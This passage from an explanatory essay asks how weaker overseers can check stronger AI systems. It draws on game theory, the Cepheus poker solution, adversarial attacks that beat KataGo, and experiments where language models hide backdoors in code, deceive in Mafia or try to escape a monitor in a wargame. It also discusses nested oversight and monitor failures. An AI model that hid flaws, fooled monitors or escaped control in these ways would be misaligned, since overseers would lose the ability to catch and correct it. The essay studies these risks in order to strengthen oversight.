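so nothing the opponent does affects the odds. Tossing the coin is therefore a safe strategy, like random play in rock-paper-scissors, and it takes almost no compute.

An overseer with time to check only one of two files can do the same. If a system has hidden a flaw in one file, and checking that file would always reveal it, an overseer who chooses by coin toss catches the flaw half the time. This holds even if the system can predict everything about the overseer except the toss. If the overseer followed a fixed method instead, a system that worked it out could always hide the flaw in the file that won't be checked.

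Most strong game programs have no such guarantee. People trust them because they have beaten their opponents so far, but those wins may be weak evidence of how they would do against an opponent built to beat them.

### Solving limit hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) fully describe a result they first published in *Science* in 2015. The strategy they computed, Cepheus, is so close to safe that a lifetime of play would probably not reveal the difference.

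Their method builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program improves by playing against itself. For each action at each decision point, the program keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much more it would have won by always taking that action there. It weights each hand by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead to that point. The program then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. If the regrets are −5 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, it never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time.

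To see why low regret leads to safe play, suppose one player has averaged u per hand over many hands, and neither player could have gained more than ε per hand by switching to any single fixed strategy. Then the player can average at most u + ε against the opponent's average strategy, and the player's own average strategy guarantees at least u − ε. The value of the game lies between these two numbers, so each average strategy is within 2ε of being safe.

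Bowling and colleagues used CFR+, a faster version that team member Oskari Tammelin had invented as a hobbyist, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Its main change is to reset negative regrets to zero after every round, so an action that has done badly for a long time is used again as soon as it does well. The team also found that the latest strategies were less exploitable than the average ones, so they used the latest. The argument about averages doesn't cover the latest strategies, but the team could check the result by computing the best possible reply to the finished strategy.

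The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ if equivalent hands count as one. Without compression, the regrets and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes. Compressed, they took up 10.9 terabytes of disk. That figure includes everything the computation stored, so the finished strategy needs no more than that. A cluster with 4,800 processor cores worked through the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days, using 900 core-years of compute.

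The best possible opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Cepheus. The big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes. For comparison, a player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths per hand.

Bowling and colleagues chose one thousandth as their target by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone would leave the lifetime average at least

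1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105

big blinds below its expected value one time in twenty. Even a perfect opponent with an edge of 0.986 thousandths would therefore have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing a lifetime behind. Extra compute can't raise that edge, because it already assumes the best possible opponent.

The guarantee applies to players who take turns as dealer. The dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so someone who never dealt would lose to a perfect opponent over time, even if they also played perfectly.

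### Good results and large weaknesses

Bowling and colleagues also computed how much older poker programs would lose to their worst possible opponents, and they played each program against Cepheus for two million hands. The table gives losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to the worst possible opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
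| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, but its worst-case loss was 65% larger. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed finer detail but didn't guarantee that the fragments would combine into a safe strategy. CFR-BR's worst-case loss was about a third of Hyperborean 2011's, but it did no better against Cepheus. Ranking these programs only by their results against Cepheus would not have revealed either difference in worst-case loss.

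All these programs were good by human standards. When the team put Cepheus online, it won 87 thousandths per hand from even the best fifth of regular visitors, far more than it won from Hyperborean 2009. Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker opponent, but a perfect opponent would have won nearly nine times that much from Hyperborean 2009.

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. According to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019), programs have beaten professionals at it by statistically significant margins. These wins are good evidence of skill, but the example of Hyperborean makes it hard to treat them as evidence of safety.

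### How large a safe strategy has to be

A weak overseer may not be able to store or compute anything like Cepheus, but a safe strategy can be much smaller than the game.

Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, consider any finite two-player zero-sum game. A pure strategy is a complete plan that leaves nothing to chance. Suppose the opponent has c pure strategies and the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs is R. For any ε > 0, a player can guarantee an average within εR of the value of the game by choosing at random, with equal chances, from a list of k pure strategies, as long as

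k ≥ ln c / (2ε²).

The list may include the same plan more than once.

To prove this, Lipton and Young draw the k plans at random from an optimal strategy, which may mix an enormous number of plans. Against any one opposing plan, the list's average result should be close to the optimal strategy's, much as a poll of k people should be close to the views of the population. The chance that the list falls short by εR or more is at most e^(−2kε²), which is below 1/c if k is larger than ln c / (2ε²). Among the opponent's c plans, the expected number that cause such a shortfall is then less than one, so at least one possible list falls short by less than εR against every opposing plan.

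If ε is 5% and the opponent has a million plans, 2,764 plans are enough for the player. If the opponent has a trillion, 5,527 are enough. Squaring the number of plans the opponent has only doubles this number, while halving ε quadruples it.

Poker is still hard despite this theorem. The number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points, so its logarithm is still enormous in limit hold'em, and each plan on the list would be a huge table. The proof also shows only that a good list exists. The theorem is most useful where each plan is simple, such as running one test, and the opponent has many ways to get around any single plan.

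Lipton and Young prove another version for a player who can wait until the opponent has committed to a plan and then use whichever plan on the list works best. An overseer that runs every check on its list is in this position. Suppose there are a million possible flaws, and some random way of picking a check catches each flaw at least half the time. Twenty checks picked this way all miss a given flaw with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, slightly less than one in a million. The expected number of flaws that all twenty miss is less than one, so some list of twenty checks catches every flaw.

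A system could know the whole list and still get no flaws through, which is much better than catching half the flaws on average. But this result depends on the assumption about the checks. If a system can invent a flaw that none of the available checks detects, a longer list won't help.

### When a larger machine can win

A small computer that has to produce its own moves, without a random source such as a coin toss, will eventually repeat itself. A larger computer might then learn the pattern. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) works out how much larger it has to be.

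A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move determine its next state. Two of these machines repeat a finite zero-sum game forever, and the payoff is the long-run average per round. Before play begins, each player picks a machine, possibly at random. The weaker player's machine has n states and the stronger player's has Q(n), which is at least n. Ben-Porath proves that if

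ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows,

then the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. Any polynomial meets this condition, so even a machine with n¹⁰⁰ states gains an advantage that shrinks to nothing as n grows.

In matching pennies, the weaker player can toss a coin n times in advance and build a machine that repeats those n results forever. An opponent that had stored the sequence would win every round, but storing it takes n bits. If n is 1,000, an opposing machine with n³ states (a billion) can store only about 30 bits.

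In the proof, the larger machine starts each cycle in one of Q(n) possible states. From any one of them, each guess depends only on tosses the machine has already seen in that cycle, so it can do noticeably better than break even on only a tiny share of sequences, and that share shrinks exponentially with n. The share of sequences that it can exploit from at least one starting state is at most Q(n) times as large, which still shrinks to zero if Q(n) grows more slowly than every exponential. For other zero-sum games, the weaker player draws the n moves from an optimal strategy for a single round.

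A machine with about e^(c × n × ln n) states, for some constant c, is large enough to win because it can have a branch for every possible n-state opponent. It identifies its opponent and then predicts every move, so the weaker player gets no more than it could guarantee without randomising. In matching pennies, the weaker player loses every round once the larger machine has identified it. Ben-Porath's construction needs at most 128 states against a two-state opponent, but its bound for a ten-state opponent is about 10²⁴. Neither theorem covers sizes in between, such as 2ⁿ.

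This is the most encouraging result so far for a weak overseer, but its scope is narrow. It limits the memory the machines use during play and ignores the work of designing them. It also assumes that the weaker player already knows how to play a single round safely. Working that out is trivial in matching pennies but took 900 core-years of computation in limit hold'em.

### A novice-level program that beats KataGo

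Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. Nobody has computed a safe strategy for the full-sized game. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, learned mainly by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did. With a few hundred visits per move (a visit is one step of its search), it is far stronger than any person.

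Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program practised against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacking program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. KataGo passed when it seemed far ahead, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules. Giving KataGo even a little search mostly defeated this attack, and a rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

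Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. It starts by building a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
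|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 96% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows are for KataGo without the passing rule, which made little difference at 4,096 visits. The 72% figure could easily be off by about 12 points, but KataGo clearly loses many games even when it searches for more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats novices. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player only one number. Ordinary games would rate KataGo far above the attacker, but the attacker's 97% score against KataGo without the passing rule, at 4,096 visits, would rate the attacker about 620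 points above KataGo.

People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the same server, with no computer help. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine won one game after giving the KataGo program a head start of nine stones. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since repeated the attack against KataGo and four other strong programs.

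The attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine could adapt its strategy to a new opponent, but the attacker kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it was playing another program.

### Why more search did not remove the weakness

KataGo's search depends on its network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network badly misjudges rings. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, sometimes until one move before the capture. When Wang and colleagues changed one stone to break a ring, without affecting which stones were alive or which moves were best, the network's evaluation changed dramatically.

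David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. Liberties are the empty points next to a group's stones, and the group survives as long as it has some. The network may count them by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, it may continue past the starting point and count the same liberties again, which would make it greatly overestimate the group's safety.

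Search can correct this only by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture, or a position close to it that the network evaluates correctly. To test how much search that takes, Wang and colleagues picked ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to save the game when using 1,600 visits. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two of the ten, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight. The attacker in those games was an early version that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits.

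The final attacker had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and it had learned to set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the early version of the attacker. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits per move. Given a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

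The attacker needs less compute here. By the rule that search depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, a thousand times as much search adds only three moves of depth if there are ten plausible moves at each turn. The attacker can cancel that gain with a trap that takes a few more moves to close.

A very early, weak version of KataGo resisted the later attacks better than the strong versions did. It played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save its stones, though it doesn't seem to have detected the traps.

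### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings in them. Within months, the original attacker won 6% of its games against KataGo without search, and none when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as before, and it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

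Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. In one, they trained KataGo against an attacker, retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the new program from scratch until it played at about the level of top professionals.

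The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each version. The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues.

| Repaired program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 18% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
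| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Different attackers produced these results, so the rows don't show how vulnerability changes with search. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Another attacker won 42% at 65,536.

Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, with small changes in their size, position or contents. People find these versions about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. The exception was the attacker that won 91% of its games in December 2023. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

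The vision transformer also weakens the explanation that the type of network is at fault. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead. A program that plays only copies of itself sees few positions that its own style of play doesn't produce, so training may never correct its misjudgments of them. CFR+, by contrast, worked through every decision point in limit hold'em in every iteration, including those that good players would rarely reach.

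The repairs did increase the compute needed for an attack. Against the nine-round version, a new attacker needed slightly more than four times the compute to go from beating KataGo at 256 visits to beating it at 1,024, and then stopped improving. Each round of training also taught KataGo to beat the attacker it had just faced, usually more than 95% of the time. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many KataGo could train against. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and suggest finding attacks with less compute or using training methods that maintain many different opponents.

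### Who can practise against whom

Both teams gave their attackers a large advantage. KataGo stayed frozen while the attacker played it as many times as necessary (about a million for the original ring attack), and the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position. An AI overseer would face the same disadvantage if the system it checks could obtain a copy of it, or could submit work repeatedly and see what gets rejected. A high average score on ordinary work would then offer little protection. Even an overseer that held 96% of the time, as the nine-round KataGo did against one attacker at 4,096 visits, would have less than a 2% chance of holding through a hundred independent attempts.

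Developers can reverse these roles because they usually control the stronger system. They can freeze it, copy it and train another program to find situations in which it fails. The Go results suggest that this program may succeed even if it is much weaker overall. This helps an overseer only if the weakness it finds affects the task being overseen. For instance, an auditor that can make a system lose at Go may be unable to make it reveal a flaw it has hidden in code.

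An overseer can also keep its network secret, limit the number of attempts, or continue learning while in use. Tseng and colleagues suggest the last of these as a defence for Go programs. Secrecy has limits, since Pelrine beat programs whose networks the attacker had never trained against. A safe strategy needs to keep only its random choices secret. Bowling and colleagues let anyone inspect Cepheus's strategy online, and an opponent who studies it can still gain at most a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

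## Language models playing overseer and adversary

An overseer and the system it checks have different jobs, unlike two Go programs playing each other. Engels and colleagues measured how well language models do each job, using four contests in which an adversary tries to misbehave and an overseer tries to stop it. They used 14 models, from a small version of Meta's Llama to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025.

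Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377. In each contest, nearly every model played as overseer against nearly every model as adversary. The researchers then gave each model one rating as overseer and another as adversary, choosing the ratings that brought the Elo formula's predictions closest to the actual win rates.

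Plotting both ratings against general ability gives two lines for each contest. The slope of a line is the number of points a model gains in that role for each extra point of general ability. Suppose the overseer and the adversary both gain x points of general ability, so that the capability gap between them stays the same. The overseer's position in the contest still changes by

(overseer's slope − adversary's slope) × x.

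If the slopes were 1.5 for overseers and 0.5 for adversaries, a 100-point rise in both sides' general ability would give the overseer a net gain of 100 points against the adversary. If the slopes were reversed, the overseer would lose 100 points, even though the gap in general ability stayed the same.

### A curve with two plateaus

The lines can't stay straight forever. A model that doesn't understand the rules gains nothing from being slightly cleverer, and neither does one that already plays perfectly. Engels and colleagues therefore propose a curve with a plateau at each end. If g is a model's general rating, its rating in the contest is

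- low, if g is at most g₁;
- low + slope × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂;
- high, if g is at least g₂.

Jones's Hex networks followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of training compute in place of general ability.

The test of this idea used a game with a known solution. Players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. If the opponent says k numbers, the first player says the next 5 − k, so each pair of turns covers five numbers.

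Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. As expected, ratings were roughly flat for the weakest models, then rose with model strength, then flattened again once the programs used the winning rule. The stronger models had higher ratings when going first than when going second, as they should in a game that the first player can always win. The weakest models fitted the curve less well, perhaps because Chatbot Arena partly measures how much people like a model's answers.

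This is an easy test for the theory, because a few lines of code are enough for perfect play. Nobody has a comparable rule for the four oversight contests, so their upper plateaus are hard to locate. For each contest, Engels and colleagues compared a straight line with curves that had one or both plateaus, and kept the one that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. Even if a straight line fits best, there may be a plateau just beyond the strongest model tested.

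### Mafia

In the party game Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) play against one secret member of the Mafia (the adversary). Each night the Mafia member removes a villager. Each day the survivors talk for three rounds and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they remove the Mafia member, who wins if only one villager is left.

Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the slope was steeper for overseers, so general ability helped models detect deception more than it helped them deceive. Engels and colleagues tested only this line-up and caution that more Mafia members, extra roles or villagers of mixed strength might change the slopes.

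The villagers also have a simple strategy that limits how much a clever opponent can gain. They can agree to draw lots each day, using a draw that everyone can see, and vote out whoever loses. If the game starts with a night, four villagers and the Mafia member remain at the first vote, and two villagers and the Mafia member at the second. The villagers then win with probability

1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15,

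or about 47%, however good the Mafia member is at lying. If the game starts with a day, the same method wins 37.5% of the time.

### Debate

In Debate, one model argues for two opposing answers to a question over three rounds, and another model judges. The judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the correct answer. It can't see the source material, if there is any. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four standard sets.

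On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, models with greater general ability were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. Two of the other sets gave similar results. On the last, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, performance in both roles stayed mostly flat as general ability increased.

The flat line for debaters is not very surprising, because the same model argues both sides and a more persuasive model helps the true answer as well as the false one. A debater is therefore not an adversary in the way a Mafia member is, and the flat line doesn't show that judges can resist a persuasive model that argues only for the false answer. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true. A reader of their forum post summarising the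 work asked whether the judge's resistance to deception would then limit debate. The results suggest that it would, because only the judge's ability made much difference.

### Backdoor Code

In Backdoor Code, the adversary tries to hide a fault in a working program, and the overseer inspects the program and decides whether it contains one. The overseer gives five independent verdicts, and the majority decides. Engels and colleagues used 225 programs from a set of competition-level problems. If the adversary can't produce a working fault after several attempts, it loses without an inspection.

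The overseer starts with the advantage in this contest. Even the strongest adversaries won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. But as the models got stronger, adversaries improved steeply while overseers barely improved, so adversaries would eventually gain the advantage if both trends continued.

The results give some reason to doubt that they would. Stronger models more often produced working faults, but those faults were no harder to detect than weaker models' working faults. The steep line therefore reflects how often models wrote working faults, a rate that can't exceed 100%. Once nearly every attempt works, adversaries can improve further only by hiding faults better, and these models showed no sign of that. Newer models may well differ. The faults were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, and real attacks may involve many files.

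### Wargames

Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building an AI as capable as people. One model plays the company's AI, which tries to escape, and another plays the monitor that tries to stop it. Each month of the story, both send five actions to a narrator, always played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which turns them into a story and tells each side what it would know. After five months, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku took no part because it often refused to play.

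Models with more general ability were better overseers but hardly better adversaries. Engels and colleagues describe adversary performance as mostly constant in their paper, but as rising slowly, with a noisier fit, in their forum post. They changed the rules so that stronger adversaries would do better, but this made little difference. One possible reason is that strong and weak models used a similar mix of strategies.

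The result may also be due to the narrator, whose general rating of 1356 was slightly below the strongest player's. An unusually good plan doesn't help a player if the narrator fails to recognise it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

### Chains of overseers

If a capability gap is too large for oversight to work, developers could try nested oversight, which splits the gap into smaller steps and has each checked model oversee the next. Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of steps.

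Let g be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final adversary, and let d be the final adversary's lead over the first overseer in the contest itself. Let a be the overseers' slope and b the adversaries'. If the chain has n equal steps, then at step j, counting from 1, and taking the first overseer's rating as zero,

overseer's rating = a × g × (j − 1)/n,

adversary's rating = d − b × g + b × g × j/n.

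The Elo formula gives the chance of success at each step, and the chain's chance is the product of these. If both slopes are 1, the adversary's lead is the same at every step, and

chance that the chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))]ⁿ.

Suppose the general gap is 500 points and, with no intermediate model, the first overseer starts 300 points behind in the contest. Adding one model halfway creates two steps and cuts the adversary's lead at each to 300 − 500 + 250 = 50 points.

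| Steps | Adversary's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best, but they barely help. Each extra step makes every contest easier but adds another contest the overseer has to win.

The gain is small even though this contest favours overseers. The adversary's lead when both sides have equal general ability is d − g. Here it is −200, so an overseer would win 76% of the time against an adversary of its own level. If d − g is zero, neither role has an advantage and a single step is always best. With y = 10^(g/(400n)), a chain of n steps succeeds with probability 1/(1 + y)ⁿ, while one step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + yⁿ). Expanding (1 + y)ⁿ gives 1 + yⁿ plus other positive terms, so the chain can never do better.

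Chains do much better when the contest strongly favours overseers. If the general gap is 1,500 points and the first overseer starts 500 points behind in the contest, one step succeeds about 5% of the time and nine steps about 93%. With the final adversary's lead in the contest fixed at 500 points, a larger general gap makes the problem easier. If the adversary needs 1,500 extra points of general ability to get that lead, an adversary equal to the overseer in general ability must be 1,000 points behind in the contest. In such contests the best number of steps approaches g × ln 10/400, where g is the general gap, or about one step for every 174 points.

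Nested oversight can therefore only multiply an advantage that overseers already have. Detecting one hidden fault, or winning one game of Mafia, doesn't make the losing model trustworthy, yet the calculation assumes that model is a reliable overseer at the next step. Developers would need some way to use a successful check to produce a model they could trust.

### What the figures at a 400-point gap assume

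Engels and colleagues apply this arithmetic to the four contests, choosing the best number of steps for each.

| Contest | Overseer's rating as models improve | Adversary's rating as models improve | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
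| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the other three, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on deception in negotiations between language models, cites the work as showing that success falls below 52% at this gap. That is true but leaves out how much lower the other three rates are.

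These are estimates from fitted lines, and the largest gap between any two models in the experiment was 274 points, not 400. The calculation assumes that every model lies exactly on its line and that the lines stay straight, with no plateau, as far as the final adversary.

The Mafia estimate shows how this can go wrong. Villagers could win at least 37.5% of the time against any opponent by drawing lots, nearly three times the estimated 13.5%. The models evidently didn't play this way, and a straight line fitted to their results has no lower limit, so it predicts ever worse results for the villagers as the Mafia member improves. A competent overseer that knew it was outmatched could do better by ignoring the discussion and drawing lots.

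In Debate and Wargames, the estimates depend little on the gap. If the adversaries' line is perfectly flat, a stronger adversary is no harder to beat, so one step is best and its success depends only on the first overseer. The low estimates then mainly reflect how poor the first overseer was at the task. Since the overseers' lines rise in both contests, a stronger first overseer should do considerably better against the same adversary.

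Engels and colleagues wrote in the forum post that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000. In the paper, however, success in Debate settles near 50%, as one would expect if judges can always guess. For the other contests, the claim requires extrapolating to a gap nearly four times as wide as the range of models tested.

Each step's result may also depend on the others. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time if they are independent. The chain would succeed 43% of the time if the steps always succeeded or failed together, and never if success at one always meant failure at the other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such links could make errors compound or shrink. Errors might be strongly linked in a chain built from one company's models, since the models would probably share training data and blind spots.

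The adversaries were also ordinary models told to play a part. Training them for it would have been more realistic, but many were proprietary models that outside researchers couldn't retrain. The attackers that beat KataGo at Go succeeded because they had practised against it, and the adversaries in these experiments had no chance to do the same. Nobody trained the overseers either. The models are now well out of date, and newer ones may have reached a plateau or changed the slopes.

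For all these reasons the percentages deserve much less weight than the finding that slopes differ between tasks. But even a large error would leave them far from the standards that other industries use. Engels and colleagues point out that US rules require civil aircraft to have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours. They propose a comparable measure for AI. If each round of oversight fails with probability p, and one failure means a permanent loss of control, then the number of rounds after which control has a 50% chance of surviving is

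ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

With a 10% failure rate per round, this half-life is about 6.6 rounds, or less than seven months if rounds are monthly. With one failure in 100,000 rounds, it is about 69,000 rounds. Reducing the number of rounds in which a single failure would be permanent also helps, and may be easier than making each round more reliable.

### Replies and related tests

Researchers have cited these experiments more than they have tried to repeat them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Engels and colleagues with asking how success depends on the capability gap, but takes a different approach. It proposes supervising an AI agent through a long series of actions by combining a preference for cautious actions with conformal methods, which use errors on earlier cases to set a threshold that limits errors on new ones. Such guarantees usually require the new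 cases to resemble the old ones, and an adversary has an incentive to make them different.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports an experiment in which oversight became more effective as the overseen model grew. The group trained models on judgments about which answers are better, with the help of a lie detector. When the detector caught 99% of lies, the rate of deceptive answers that it missed fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 14% for one with 405 billion. Alibaba's Qwen models showed a similar trend, though less clearly when the detector was less accurate.

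That is encouraging, but the experiment fixed the detector's accuracy in advance. In Engels and colleagues' terms, it held the overseer's skill constant against every model, so it doesn't show whether larger models would be harder to detect in practice.

Evidence from real use would be more informative than any of these tests, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there was still no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

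### When stronger overseers miss the same things

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026) describes a task where switching to a stronger model would probably have been the wrong way to fix a failing overseer, even though a plot of overseers' ratings against general ability might suggest that fix.

The overseers in Xu's test monitored an assistant that served several customers. When a customer asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, the overseer read the exchange and decided whether the assistant had given out somebody else's. In the easiest version, the wrong answer was obviously the wrong kind of detail, such as a blood type instead of an address. A 20-line program that checked for this scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

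Stronger models didn't do noticeably better. The rank correlation between capability and performance was only 0.15, although with nine models only a very strong relationship would have shown up. Performance improved far more when Xu added one sentence telling seven of the models to check whether the answer was the right kind of thing for the question. Their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the shortfall from 100%. Xu could not explain the remaining 16.2 percentage points, which may depend on capability.

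In other versions, no amount of strength could have helped. Suppose an overseer approves a certain set of records and rejects the rest. If clean exchanges and leaks are equally common, its accuracy is

1/2 + 1/2 × (chance of approving a clean exchange − chance of approving a leak).

If the wrong address looks just as plausible as the right one, clean exchanges and leaks produce the same records with the same probabilities. The two chances in the brackets are then equal for any overseer, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. All nine models scored about 50%, the best score possible.

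An overseer needs more evidence to do better. Xu changed the other customer's data and repeated the request, so that a leak would be revealed if the answer changed too. The table gives average accuracy with and without an explicit instruction to compare the answers.

| What the overseer had | No instruction to compare | Told what to compare |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
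| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored detail (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking a model to imagine the second run was useless, because it mostly repeated the answer it had already seen. All six models, some much weaker than the best available, made no mistakes when given the true detail and a rule for comparing it.

Nobody was trying to fool these overseers, so the test is closer to catching accidents than to containing an adversary. The same approach was less reliable at detecting whether a model agrees with whatever the user already believes, with individual models scoring from 50% to 100% when a second run and a rule were used.

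What overseers compare affects both which leaks they catch and how often they flag harmless exchanges. When a leak could appear either in the requested detail or in a passing remark, overseers who compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of the leaks there and 1.4% of those elsewhere. Overseers told to look for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless exchanges. GPT-4o followed that instruction less literally and flagged 6% of harmless exchanges, but it caught only 40% of the leaks outside the requested detail.

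## Proof checkers and verified software

The overseers in Xu's privacy test made no mistakes once they had the true answer and a rule for comparing it. A proof checker, a program that decides whether a mathematical proof is valid, always works this way, because the proof contains everything the checker needs and the checker applies fixed rules. Proof checkers are the clearest case of a weak party resisting a much stronger one.

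### How a small program judges a stronger one

Suppose a checker builds whole numbers from 0 with an operation called "next", so that 1 is next(0), 2 is next(1) and so on. It has two rules for addition:

- a + 0 = a
- a + next(b) = next(a + b)

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is then

2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

The checker compares each step with the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps, but checking one sequence takes only twenty comparisons.

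Lean, a widely used proof checker, applies the same principle with a richer set of rules. A small core program, the kernel, makes the final check, so nobody has to trust whatever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

If the rules are sound and the kernel applies them correctly, no false statement has a proof that the kernel will accept. Giving the prover more compute doesn't change this, just as more search doesn't help a chess engine break a fortress. The prover can still fail on purpose, because a checker can't make it look for a proof.

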